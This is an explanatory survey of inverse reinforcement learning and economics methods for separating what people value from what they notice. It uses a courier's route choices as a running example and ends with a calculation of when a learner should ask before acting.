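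Suppose 10% of couriers are awake, the courtyard is open, and a toll of 0.1 points on the main road wakes another 1% of couriers. The toll raises the courtyard's share by 1.0 percentage points, from 9.5% to 10.5%. A discount of 0.1 points on the courtyard would have raised it by only 0.04 percentage points, because the couriers who are asleep never hear of the discount. The gap between the two effects, divided by the courtyard's original share, is about 10%, which matches the proportional rise in attention from 10% to 11% of couriers.

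This calculation shows how attention changes but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone is attentive once the default is bad enough or that attention follows a particular curve as the default's price rises. Under the second assumption, responses at two different default prices are enough to find the level.

The formula divides by the share of people who choose option j. If no courier ever takes the courtyard, that share and both responses are zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A learner could use this method only for routes that some experts sometimes take, and only where the routes' costs vary.

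### A test with the right answer known

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method with an experiment in which they controlled what people could consider. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked each student to make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and more expensive goods were more likely to appear. At the end, each student received the good from one of their choices, picked at random, and paid for it out of the $25.

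The researchers then analysed the 7,450 choices as if they didn't know which goods had been on each screen. A standard model, which assumed that students had considered all ten goods, estimated the effect of an extra dollar at −0.05, compared with −0.17 when calculated from the actual screens. Expensive goods had appeared more often, so students had bought them more often, and the standard model therefore underestimated how much higher prices put students off. The attention model gave −0.20 or −0.16, depending on how the researchers fitted it.

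The standard model also made rarity look like dislike. Students valued one of the rarely shown goods about $2 more than the comparison good, but the standard model's estimates imply that they valued it about $26 less. The attention model got the direction right, although its estimates for the rarely shown goods were imprecise.

The experiment's screens followed the same rule for attention that the model assumed, which made the test easier for the method. The experiment therefore shows that the method can separate taste from attention when that rule is correct, but not that people's attention follows the rule.

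Abaluck and Adams-Prassl next applied a version of the model to Medicare Part D, the American prescription-drug insurance programme for older people. The 79,286 people in their sample each had about 12 plans to choose from, and 93.7% kept the plan they already had. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their current plan's premium as to other plans' premiums.

| | Everyone considers every plan | Attention is limited |
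|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of getting used to a new plan | $1,224 | $287 |
| People who consider any plan but their own | All | 15% |
| Average number of plans considered | About 12 | 1.97 |

If economists assume that people pay full attention to their options, they can explain why so many stay with their current plan only by supposing that people find a new plan very hard to get used to. A learner makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes the courier weighed every route and infers that the courier dislikes saving time.

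The estimates matter for a proposal to move people automatically to cheaper plans, with the right to move back. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, because for many people the savings would not make up for the trouble of changing. They estimate large benefits from moving only those who would save at least $300. So even when many people overlook cheaper plans, moving everyone can be a poor policy.

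### Asymmetry without inattention

The symmetry argument assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever option a person chooses. Bhattacharya and Martin give a counterexample in which everybody considers everything. Let m be the money a person has left after paying. Options 2 and 3 are worth m plus a random element, but option 1 is worth (1 + λ)m plus a random element, so leftover money is more useful to people who choose option 1. A camper van, for example, might be more fun for an owner who can still afford trips. Then:

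∂P(1)/∂p(2) = P(1) × P(2)

∂P(2)/∂p(1) = (1 + λ) × P(1) × P(2)

If λ is 1, the second response is twice the first, even though nobody has overlooked anything. Economists call this an *income effect*, because the amount of money people have changes which option they prefer. When λ is zero, there is no income effect and the responses are symmetric.

Couriers mostly give up time rather than money, and the same thing can happen with time. If a courier minds a minute in traffic on the main road twice as much as a minute waiting at the courtyard gate, each minute of delay on the main road will affect the courier's choices twice as much. A robot that counted all minutes equally would attribute the difference to inattention.

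Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that their assumption about prices is substantive. They can partly test it when there are many options, because inattention produces a particular pattern of asymmetries. With a default and three other options, there are six possible asymmetries but only four unknown changes in attention to explain them. In the bookstore experiment, the pattern was consistent with the attention model and clearly inconsistent with a model in which students considered everything but reacted differently to the price of each good. With only a main road and a courtyard, there is a single asymmetry, so the assumption can't be tested this way.

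Symmetric responses don't prove full attention either. If prices don't affect which options people consider, the responses stay symmetric even when attention is limited. This fits Bhattacharya and Martin's result that such people choose just like others who consider everything. For example, if couriers never think of the courtyard, whatever the toll on the main road, their choices would show no asymmetry.

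### Assuming that people consider at least a few options

Researchers can avoid modeling attention in detail by assuming only that everyone considers some minimum number of options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) shows that this assumption lets them learn something about how tastes vary without knowing how people form their consideration sets. The method gives a range of possibilities rather than a single estimate.

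The minimum limits how bad a choice can be. Someone who considers at least three of five routes can't end up with either of their two worst, since at least one of the three must be better. If 30% of couriers take the riverside lane, at least 30% must rank it among their best three. A higher minimum narrows the range of preferences that could explain the choices.

This doesn't help the robot with the courtyard. Even if every courier considers at least four of the five routes, the courtyard could always be the one they miss. The robot could be sure they had considered it only if the minimum were all five, which amounts to assuming full attention again.

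Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2020), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, get more precise answers by restricting tastes instead. They study how households choose deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays, for home insurance and two kinds of car insurance. In their model, households' tastes differ only in how averse they are to risk. For any two policies, there is one level of risk aversion above which households prefer the safer policy and below which they prefer the riskier one.

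Suppose a toll road costs £4 and saves eight minutes over a free road, so couriers who value a minute at more than 50p prefer it. If the toll rises slightly, only couriers who value a minute at almost exactly 50p might switch, and only if they had considered both roads. By varying the toll from nothing to more than anyone would pay, an observer can test each group of couriers in turn, according to how much they value their time. If only 60% of couriers ever respond, the other 40% can't have been comparing the two roads.

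Barseghyan and colleagues also found a way to fit the model without listing every consideration set. The model explained the insurance choices better than a standard model with full attention and random variation in taste. In their estimates, households were strongly averse to risk on average, yet more likely to consider low-coverage policies than high-coverage ones. Limited consideration cost an estimated $49 per household.

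The method suits insurance because the policies differ only in price and deductible, and the researchers can see both. A robot would need an equally complete description of each route. If the description covered only minutes and tolls, the model would rank an unused courtyard that was quicker and free above the main road for every courier. It could then explain the courtyard's zero share only if nobody ever considered it, so a robot relying on the model would mistake a hospital's ban on the courtyard for an oversight by the couriers.

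### Following the same people over time

Repeated choices can separate explanations that fit a single day's data equally well. Suppose 60% of couriers take the main road one morning and 40% the lane. Every courier might know both routes and alternate between them, or some might know only one. A month of records for each courier would show which explanation is right.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Discrete Choice and Welfare Analysis with Unobserved Choice Sets*, use repeated choices to recover how tastes and consideration sets vary together. They assume that the sets are *nested*, meaning that of any two people, one considers everything the other does and possibly more. This might be true of couriers if they all learn the main road first, then the ring road, then the lane. The assumption would fail if one courier knew the lane but not the ring road and another knew the reverse.

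Another approach is to treat the options a person has chosen in the past as their consideration set. Guevara (2026) proves in *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set* that this leads to correct estimates of taste as the numbers of people and past choices grow, provided people follow the Boltzmann rule and their chances of choosing each option stay the same over time. In simulations, as few as five past choices seemed to be enough, but the method failed when the options' features changed between choices.

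For the courier with forty trips by the main road, Guevara's method gives a set containing only that route, so the robot's belief about the courtyard would not change. Longer records would help only if they included a trip through the courtyard.

### When the values are already known

All these methods try to recover tastes. Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bounding Consideration Probabilities in Consider-Then-Choose Ranking Models* that even a learner who already knows people's tastes may be unable to determine the exact probability that they consider each item. In their model, each item comes to mind independently, people rank their top few by applying the Boltzmann rule repeatedly, and the data leave out occasions when too few items came to mind.

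Suppose couriers have one good route and one bad route, always take the better of those they think of, and take the bad one on 20% of recorded trips. The good route might come to mind 80% of the time and the bad one always. Or the good route might come to mind 50% of the time and the bad one 25%. In that case, at least one route comes to mind on 62.5% of occasions and only the bad one on 12.5%, so the bad route again makes up 20% of recorded trips.

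The data do limit the possibilities. If people value item i more than item j but choose i less often, they must think of i less often. Let c be the number of times they choose i for each time they choose j. When c is 1 or less:

p(i) / (1 − p(i)) ≤ c × p(j) / (1 − p(j))

Here p is the probability that an item comes to mind. If people choose the better route half as often as the worse one, and the worse one comes to mind 80% of the time, the better one comes to mind at most 67% of the time. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues can also bound each probability separately if they make an assumption about how many items people consider on average.

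They applied the method to a psychology experiment about American history. Participants named the three states that they thought had contributed most, and rated a random list of ten states. The ratings showed how important people thought each state was when they didn't have to recall it themselves, so the difference between the two tasks reflected what came to mind. The probability of coming to mind was between 0.59 and 1 for both Massachusetts and Virginia, and at most 0.11 for Missouri.

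A robot can't apply the formula directly to the courtyard, because it would first have to know that the courtyard is better than the main road. But it could apply the formula to shortcuts whose status somebody has checked. That would give it a range for q, the chance that couriers consider an open shortcut. It can't get that range from the forty trips.

### Pooling experts who share a blind spot

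These methods learn from differences between people, so a blind spot that everyone shares limits how much additional experts help, just as one courier's blind spot limited what ten rounds could show. If no courier ever thinks of the courtyard, every consideration set that includes it has probability zero. Manski's formula then multiplies the courtyard's value by zero, so that value doesn't affect any choice, however many couriers the robot observes.

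If even a few couriers would notice an open courtyard, observing a large group is very informative. The table gives the probability that the courtyard is closed when no courier has used it, starting from a prior of 50%. It assumes that any courier who considers an open courtyard uses it at least once.

| Couriers observed | Each has a separate 1% chance of noticing it | 40% chance that the whole profession overlooks it; otherwise as in the previous column |
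|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 62% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 71% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 71% |

A thousand couriers are enough for the robot to be almost certain of a ban if they notice things independently, but another nine thousand add nothing if they may all have learned the same habits. The records are identical in the two columns, so the robot has to estimate the chance of a shared blind spot from other evidence, such as how couriers train or how often whole firms have missed shortcuts that later proved to be open.

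Pooling can also mislead when the options people see depend on what they like. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food-delivery app where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The app adds an expensive new sushi restaurant, mostly to the feeds of people who already order sushi. The old sushi restaurant then gets 90% of the orders from feeds that include the new one and 10% from feeds that don't. The new restaurant seems to have made the old one far more popular, although it hasn't changed anybody's order. Wang proves that such sorting can produce any pattern of choices, even among people who consider everything they see.

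The same problem would arise if a dispatcher gave hospital rounds to the couriers who like them. Wang addresses it by comparing several markets where tastes differ but the rule for assigning menus is the same, and where the data record which menu each person saw. A delivery company with branches in several towns might have records of which rounds each courier was offered, but it wouldn't have records of which options each courier considered.

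To get around a blind spot that the couriers share, the robot needs to learn from people with different experience. Taxi drivers take patients to the hospital every day and may have noticed what lies behind the archway. If a few of them regularly cut through it, the robot would learn more from them than from thousands of extra couriers. But it would still have to check that the same rules apply to both groups, because a hospital may admit taxis to a courtyard that it closes to delivery vans.

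## Can a learner estimate values and attention together?

Economists usually observe a few choices from each of many people, while a robot that learns from one expert observes long sequences of actions. Machine-learning researchers have tried to infer from such sequences both what a person values and what they notice.

### Two unknowns in one calculation

Let θ stand for the reward parameters, such as the courtyard's value, and φ for the attention parameters, such as the chance that the courier considers an open shortcut. After seeing the demonstrations D, the learner wants the probability of every combination of the two:

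P(θ, φ | D) ∝ P(θ, φ) × Σ_C [ P(C | θ, φ) × Π_t P(a_t | C, θ) ]

The first factor on the right is the learner's belief before it sees any demonstrations. The sum runs over every possible consideration set C, and the product runs over every recorded action a_t. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case where the full menu has probability 1. The formula assumes that the courier keeps the same set throughout. If the courier forms a new set on each trip, the sum moves inside the product.

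Suppose the robot initially assigns a 30% probability to the courtyard being forbidden. It has no information about how observant the courier is, so it treats every value of q, the probability that the courier considers an open shortcut, as equally likely.

| What the robot knows | Chance of a ban | Average estimate of q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 50% |
| Forty trips by the main road | 46% | 41% |
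| The trips, and that the courtyard is open | 0% | 33% |
| The trips, and that the courtyard is closed | 100% | 50% |

The trips raise the robot's estimate of how likely a ban is and lower its estimate of how attentive the courier is, because either a ban or inattention could explain them. If the robot then learns that the courtyard is open, it can infer that the courier missed it and probably misses other things too.

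The robot can also learn about attention from the courier's choices elsewhere. If it knows of 20 other open shortcuts and the courier uses 14 of them, its average estimate of q rises to 68% before it considers the courtyard data. After accounting for the forty trips, it puts the chance of a ban at 57%. So joint inference helps most when the same attention parameters affect many choices and the learner already knows the right answer in some of them.

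*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields have arrived at similar formulas, and in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Economists often explain apparently random choices by assuming that the person knows something the observer doesn't. That explanation doesn't apply to a courier who overlooks an open courtyard, because the observer may be the one who knows more.

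### Ignorant and mistaken people

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, calculated a joint posterior over a person's preferences, beliefs, randomness and susceptibility to temptation. In one example, someone walks to a doughnut shop even though another was closer. They may not have known the nearer shop was open, or they may prefer the farther one. They may also have set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way.

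The model gives each explanation a probability. When 31 people wrote their own explanations of the same walk, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the model gave the highest probability. Ignorance and preference ranked above temptation both in people's explanations and in the model's. In another test, a person chose a doughnut shop on two outings and the vegetarian café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought so too.

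These tests show that the model's inferences are much like people's, but people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who are wrong about what their actions will do. Their method first uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs about the world that would make those actions sensible. It then keeps those beliefs fixed and uses them to infer what the person wants in a new task.

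Even with known rewards, one task isn't enough to work out what a person believes their actions will do. If the person is trying to reach a target, a learner could explain anything they do by supposing that they expect every action to take them straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. They also tried limiting the person's supposed beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce.

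Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and they played as if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did, which was the explanation that best fit their play. The researchers used these beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose controls that would take the craft there. Players then landed successfully more often and crashed less.

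Reddy and colleagues write that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn. In their test on a simulated grid, estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

A delivery company could use the two-stage approach by studying couriers on streets whose rules it knows. But it would have to assume that couriers notice courtyards about as often as they notice the shortcuts on those streets.

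Some people ignore information rather than options. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad the doctor considers each kind of mistake. An observer can learn the threshold by watching the doctor decide uncertain cases, but not clear ones, where every doctor would make the same choice.

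By their formula, 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, if the probabilities the doctor faces are spread evenly. The same number is enough if the doctor ignores some test results and the observer knows which ones. If the observer doesn't know, halving the error can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. In that case, the guarantee also depends on a technical condition, without which the threshold may be impossible to recover.

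The courier's 15% threshold for crossing would be just as informative. If the courier crosses the courtyard when a closure seems unlikely and avoids it otherwise, the robot can work out how the gain from an open courtyard compares with the loss from a closed one. But a courier who never thinks of the courtyard has no threshold to find, whereas the doctor always considers both treating and not treating.

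Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this kind of work assumes the way people act doesn't change over time. A courier who discovered the courtyard on the twenty-fifth trip would violate that assumption. A learner that ignored the order of the trips would miss the best available evidence that the courier had earlier overlooked the courtyard.

### Attention-aware inverse planning

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), by Banerjee and colleagues, gives a more detailed model of attention. It builds on *value-guided construal*, a theory that people plan with a simplified version of a task. A *construal* is the set of objects in this simplified version. A driver overtaking on a motorway might include the car ahead and the car in the next lane, but leave out a car parked at the roadside.

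The theory scores each construal C by how well a plan based on it would work, minus the effort of keeping its objects in mind:

score(C) = V(π_C) − |C|

Here π_C is the best plan for the simplified task, V(π_C) is the reward that plan would earn in the *real* task, and |C| is the number of objects. Including the parked car would subtract 1 point without improving the plan, so the best construal leaves it out.

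Experience can also bias attention. Somebody who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice by habit, while somebody from southern California may not. Banerjee and colleagues give each kind of object a bias λ, which is negative if the driver tends to ignore it. If n_i(C) is the number of objects of kind i in the construal, the driver chooses C with probability:

P(C) ∝ exp( V(π_C) − |C| + Σ λ_i n_i(C) )

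To estimate the biases, the learner takes each recorded drive, calculates its probability under each construal, weights that by the probability of the construal, and adds up the results. It then finds the values of λ that make the recorded drives most probable. This sum has the same form as Manski's sum over consideration sets, but each term involves the probability of a whole sequence of actions.

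### A thousand simulated drivers

The first test took place in a small grid containing parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. The driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for hitting a cone or 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. Ice had no penalty of its own, but a car on it had a 40% chance of slipping sideways, perhaps into something else.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a random bias between −50 and 50 for each of the three kinds of object. Every driver made five drives in each of 25 layouts. From each driver's 125 drives, the method recovered the biases for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars.

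The formula explains why biases with serious consequences were harder to recover. Noticing a cone in the way saves at most 10 points, less 1 point for the effort, so any bias below −9 makes the driver more likely to ignore it than not. Noticing a parked car in the way saves nearly 200 points, because a crash also forfeits the reward for reaching the goal. Even a bias of −50 can't outweigh that, so drivers with very different biases all avoid the car, and a learner can't tell from their behaviour which bias they have.

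A similar calculation gives the probability that the courier notices the courtyard. Suppose the courier has no bias and always makes the best plan for the chosen construal. Noticing an open courtyard gains 3 points and loses 1, so the courier notices it with probability e² / (1 + e²), or 88%. Noticing a closed one still loses 1 point but gains nothing, because the courier takes the main road either way, so the probability falls to 27%. The model predicts that people think of prohibited shortcuts less often, as Phillips and Cushman's experiments suggest, without any special rule about prohibitions. But it scores construals using rewards that a courier who had never thought about the courtyard might not know.

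### Could a different reward explain the same driving?

An ordinary learner might still predict a distracted driver well if it could find a suitable reward function. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 drives by a driver with a bias of −10 towards ice. They fitted an inverse reinforcement learning model that was given the true rewards but could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between two cones. The model could also adjust its estimates of how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver cared about the future.

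The fit was poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crossed only the first. It also drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

The comparison covers only a few reward functions. A reward function with a separate number for every action on every square could reproduce how often the driver took each action, but only by rewarding the driver for going onto ice. A robot that adopted those rewards would seek out ice, even though the driver had only failed to notice it.

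### Real roads, simulated drivers

For a harder test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each scene, one car had to interact closely with others. When the scenes were replayed in a simulator, a trained driving program controlled that car and could see only one other vehicle at a time, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

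Three biases influenced which vehicle a simulated driver saw: how far the vehicle was from straight ahead, whether it was travelling in the same direction, and whether it was approaching. The method reliably recovered these biases for 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. More data brought little improvement.

Estimating attention from behaviour is therefore feasible in complicated traffic, at least when the driver's attention works as the model assumes. But the experiments used simulated drivers whose reward was known, so they did not solve the problem of estimating values and attention together. The researchers list joint estimation and tests on human behaviour as future work. Their model also fixes a driver's attention at the start of each drive, although real drivers notice new things as they go.

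The main obstacle for the robot is needing to know the reward. If the company told it that the courtyard was open and worth 8, forty trips that didn't use the courtyard would show that the courier had a strong bias against noticing courtyards. But the robot is trying to use the courier's attention to find out whether the courtyard is open.

### Estimating both

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, estimated rewards and attention together. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in an enclosed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise she can walk through the building, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers it.

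They turned this story into three small mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Some walls had notches that people could walk through, but not everybody noticed them. In the hardest case, a simulated person who preferred pink and didn't notice the notches reached pink in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. A learner that inferred only rewards was confident that the person preferred yellow. Another learner also considered whether the person understood the notches, and it correctly inferred a preference for pink.

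The joint method succeeded because the person could reach pink in one maze without using a notch. Somebody who preferred yellow would have chosen yellow in that maze too, and somebody who preferred pink and understood notches would have reached pink every time. Only somebody who preferred pink but did not understand notches would have made all three journeys.

Rane and colleagues also showed the journeys to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with at least 98% in each of the other three. The instructions had told participants that notches were easy to miss and that everyone would go to their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it, so they didn't have to come up with the right explanation themselves. The researchers had also given the learner only two kinds of attention to choose between, and they acknowledge that such a simple list would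 be inadequate in the real world.

Similarly, the courier's other trips could show that they like saving time, which would keep the robot from concluding that they enjoy a long drive. But the courier cares about both the goal of a journey and whether the route is allowed, and trips to other destinations don't show whether vehicles may cross the courtyard.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do if it ignores what people fail to notice. The limit grows with the size of the rewards, the weight on future rewards and the gap between what people expect and what would really happen. But it can be too loose to help when people completely overlook a passage. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the limit on the loss is 180 points, although no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20.

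Newer work estimates other kinds of imperfection alongside preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which their own interests could conflict with those of others or with the environment. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each of these interests, how often it looked only one step ahead, and how strongly it tended to repeat its choices. These joint estimates predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

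Accurate predictions in a new game are better evidence than a good fit to the old one, because a learner that had mistaken short-sightedness for selfishness would tend to predict badly once the incentives changed. But a player in these games who looks only one step ahead still considers every available action and overlooks only later consequences, so the method can't represent a courier who never thinks of the courtyard.

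*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't model attention. It assumes that somebody can state the most that each demonstrator might lose compared with the best possible behaviour, and it keeps every reward function that fits those limits. If the courier's limit is 1 point per trip, the courtyard can't be worth more than 6, which rules out 8. If the limit is 3 points, both 8 and minus 12 remain possible. This method avoids overstating what the robot knows, but the answer depends on a limit that the robot can't learn from the trips.

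### When ignoring an option is rational

People may ignore the courtyard because finding out about it isn't worth the effort. Under the earlier evaluation-cost rule, they make a single decision about whether to find out, such as whether to make a phone call. In theories of *rational inattention*, they can instead choose how much to learn, and more precise information takes more effort.

Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, sets out the standard version. The person maximises expected reward minus κ times the amount of information used, where κ is the cost of one unit. Information here means *mutual information*, a measure of how closely the person's choices follow the true situation. If r(a, ω) is the reward of action a in situation ω, the best strategy has the form:

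P(a | ω) ∝ P(a) × exp( r(a, ω) / κ )

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/κ, except for the factor P(a), which is how often the person takes the action across all situations. If P(a) is zero, the person never takes the action, however good it is in a given situation.

The theory also implies when P(a) will be zero. Suppose the courier believes that the courtyard is open with probability p. Crossing gains 3 points if it is open and loses 17 if it is closed, and the courier ignores it completely if:

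p × exp(3/κ) + (1 − p) × exp(−17/κ) ≤ 1

| Cost of information (κ) | The courier ignores the courtyard if its chance of being open seems to be at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 70% |
| Too high to learn anything | 85% |

A courier who thinks most courtyards are closed may have good reason to ignore one, even if it is open. An unused courtyard therefore gives the robot evidence of what the courier expected to find there, but not direct evidence of what is there.

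When a person sometimes takes an action, a robot can use the formula to learn a good deal about both their values and their attention. Suppose the courtyard is open on 91% of days, and the robot knows which days those were. The courier crosses on 90% of open days and 14% of closed ones, or about 83% of all days. The odds of crossing are 1.82 times the overall odds on an open day and 0.033 times the overall odds on a closed day. The natural logarithms of these two numbers are about 0.6 and −3.4, so crossing a closed courtyard loses about 5.7 times as much as crossing an open one gains. The true loss is 17 and the true gain is 3, which gives the same ratio.

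However, the choices don't determine the scale, because a courier with twice the gains and losses and twice the cost of information would behave identically. If the courier never crosses, all the odds are zero and the calculation can't be done.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, also warns against expecting a single answer. The monograph describes tests of whether an agent, such as a radar that adjusts its own settings, is maximising some reward function within its limits, and applies the same approach to agents that choose what to observe as well as what to do. When an agent passes the basic test, the result is a set of possible reward functions, because any transformation that preserves the ranking of outcomes would produce the same choices.

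### Evidence beyond choices

All these methods would be easier to use if the robot had separate evidence of what the courier considered. Banerjee and colleagues note that recent models of drivers' attention already use such evidence from eye movements and reaction times.

How much evidence of attention helps depends on how often it is wrong. In an example with invented rates, 30% of shortcuts are forbidden, and couriers consider half of the forbidden shortcuts and half of the allowed ones. A camera in the van records at least one close look at the archway from 80% of couriers who have considered the courtyard, but also from 30% of those who haven't.

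| Evidence, in addition to the forty trips | Chance of a ban |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Proof that the courier considered the courtyard | 100% |
| A close look at the archway | 61% |
| No close look | 36% |
| Proof that the courier overlooked it | 30% |

As before, proof of an oversight cancels only the effect of the trips, and the remaining 30% is still too high for the robot to cross.

Gaze can mislead because people look at things for many reasons. A careful driver checks an archway for pedestrians without thinking of it as a route. A courier who ruled out the courtyard years ago may no longer look at it.

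*Response times* have the same weakness. A pause at the turning could mean that the courier is comparing routes, waiting for a cyclist to pass or reading a message. A quick choice might be a habit that began when the courier deliberately rejected the other route.

A *search log* might show that the courier's navigation app displayed the courtyard route, but the courier may have read only the first suggestion. A missing search is also hard to interpret, because a courier who already knows that the courtyard is closed has no reason to look it up. The app may also leave out private roads, in which case the route would be missing from the log whether or not the courier considered it.

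*Spoken reasoning* can be more specific. A courier who mutters "not through there, the ambulances" has considered the courtyard and given a reason for rejecting it. Silence is weaker evidence, since people rarely mention actions they would never take. Asking couriers to think aloud may also make them consider routes they would otherwise miss, so the recording would overstate their usual attention.

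People may also be unable to report what they have got wrong. The Lunar Lander players rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. On average they gave 2.75 to "My intended actions were carried out", so they could tell that the spacecraft wasn't doing what they wanted. But they gave 4.58, slightly above neutral, to "I intuitively understood the physics of the game". With the computer's help, the averages rose to 5.25 and 6.00. Only their recorded actions suggested that they had misjudged the speed of the game. This is a small test of self-report, with only 12 players.

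A *stated shortlist* can be too long or too short. If couriers write it after the round, they may include routes they first thought of while writing. They may also leave out routes they dismissed at once, unless the instructions ask for those, as they did in the dinner experiments. A list written before the round is more useful, especially if it shows what the courier crossed out. If the courtyard is crossed out, the robot can infer with fair confidence that the courier considered and rejected it, although the reason may have been a slow gate that the hospital has since removed.

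## When should the learner ask, and what should it ask?

The robot can avoid much of the guesswork about what the courier had in mind by asking whether it may cross. But answering takes someone's time and the answer may be wrong, so the robot has to work out when a question is worth asking.

### The value of a question

Compared with the main road, the courtyard gains 3 points if it is allowed and loses 17 if it is forbidden. Let p be the probability that it is forbidden, and suppose that a question costs 1 point and always gets a true answer. For a single trip, the robot's three choices are worth:

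use the courtyard: 3(1 − p) − 17p = 3 − 20p

avoid it: 0

ask, then use it if allowed: 3(1 − p) − 1 = 2 − 3p

Asking is better than using the courtyard without asking when p is above 1/17, or about 6%, because the expected harm it prevents then outweighs the burden of the question. Asking is better than avoiding the courtyard when p is below 2/3. Above that, the answer will probably be no, and the robot would have to take the main road even after asking.

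In the earlier example, 30% of shortcuts are closed and couriers consider half of the open ones, so p is 46%. At that p, using the courtyard loses 6.2 points on average, avoiding it gains nothing and asking gains 0.6, so the robot should ask.

If asking a question deducts c points, the limits become c/17 and 1 − c/3. They meet at 15% when c is 2.55, so asking is never worthwhile for a single trip if the deduction is larger than that.

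### What moves the limits

| Situation | Use the courtyard if p is below | Avoid it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| One trip, true answer | 5.9% | 67% |
| Forty trips, true answer | 0.15% | 99% |
| One trip, loss of 1,700 instead of 17 | 0.06% | 67% |
| One trip, one answer in ten wrong | 8.3% | 39% |
| Forty trips, one answer in ten wrong | 2.1% | 61% |

The robot should ask whenever p lies between the lower and upper limits. Repeated use widens this range because one answer applies to all forty trips. The lower limit of 0.15% assumes that if the robot didn't ask, it would cross a forbidden courtyard forty times without anybody noticing. If the hospital complained after the first crossing, the robot could stop, and the lower limit would return to 5.9%.

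With quick complaints like that, even trial and error looks attractive. At a p of 46%, a robot that tries the courtyard without asking gains about 57 points over forty trips, compared with 64 for one that asks. But trial and error is attractive only if the robot can make up for the first mistake later. If the mistake could kill a patient, the loss may be 1,700 or far more, and the robot should ask unless it is almost certain that the courtyard is open.

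Wrong answers narrow the range of p where asking is worthwhile. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking at a p of 46% is no longer worthwhile for a single trip. A wrong yes does much more damage than a wrong no. If the courier never wrongly says yes, asking is worthwhile as long as fewer than 38% of open courtyards get a wrong no. If the courier never wrongly says no, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than 8% of closed courtyards get a wrong yes.

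When harm is severe, one fallible yes may not be enough. If one answer in ten is wrong, a yes lowers p from 46% to about 9%, but with a possible loss of 1,700, crossing is worthwhile only if p is below 0.2%. The robot should then ask the hospital rather than the same courier again, because a courier with a false belief will probably repeat it.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a learner misjudges how reliable people are. A learner that sets the rationality parameter β too high becomes overconfident. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the learner assigns to that response under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Setting β too low did less harm. They recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, by first asking people to respond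 as if they had a reward function that the learner already knows. The delivery company could similarly ask couriers about courtyards whose status it has checked, and count the wrong answers of each kind.

### Noticing that something is missing

A robot can ask only if it realises that it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tackle this problem for designers who write a reward function themselves and leave something out. In their example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function contains no sensible value for it. The method has four steps:

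1. The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, rather than as a complete definition of it.
2. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward function if the resulting behaviour would have served her true aims in the *training environment*, the setting she had in mind.
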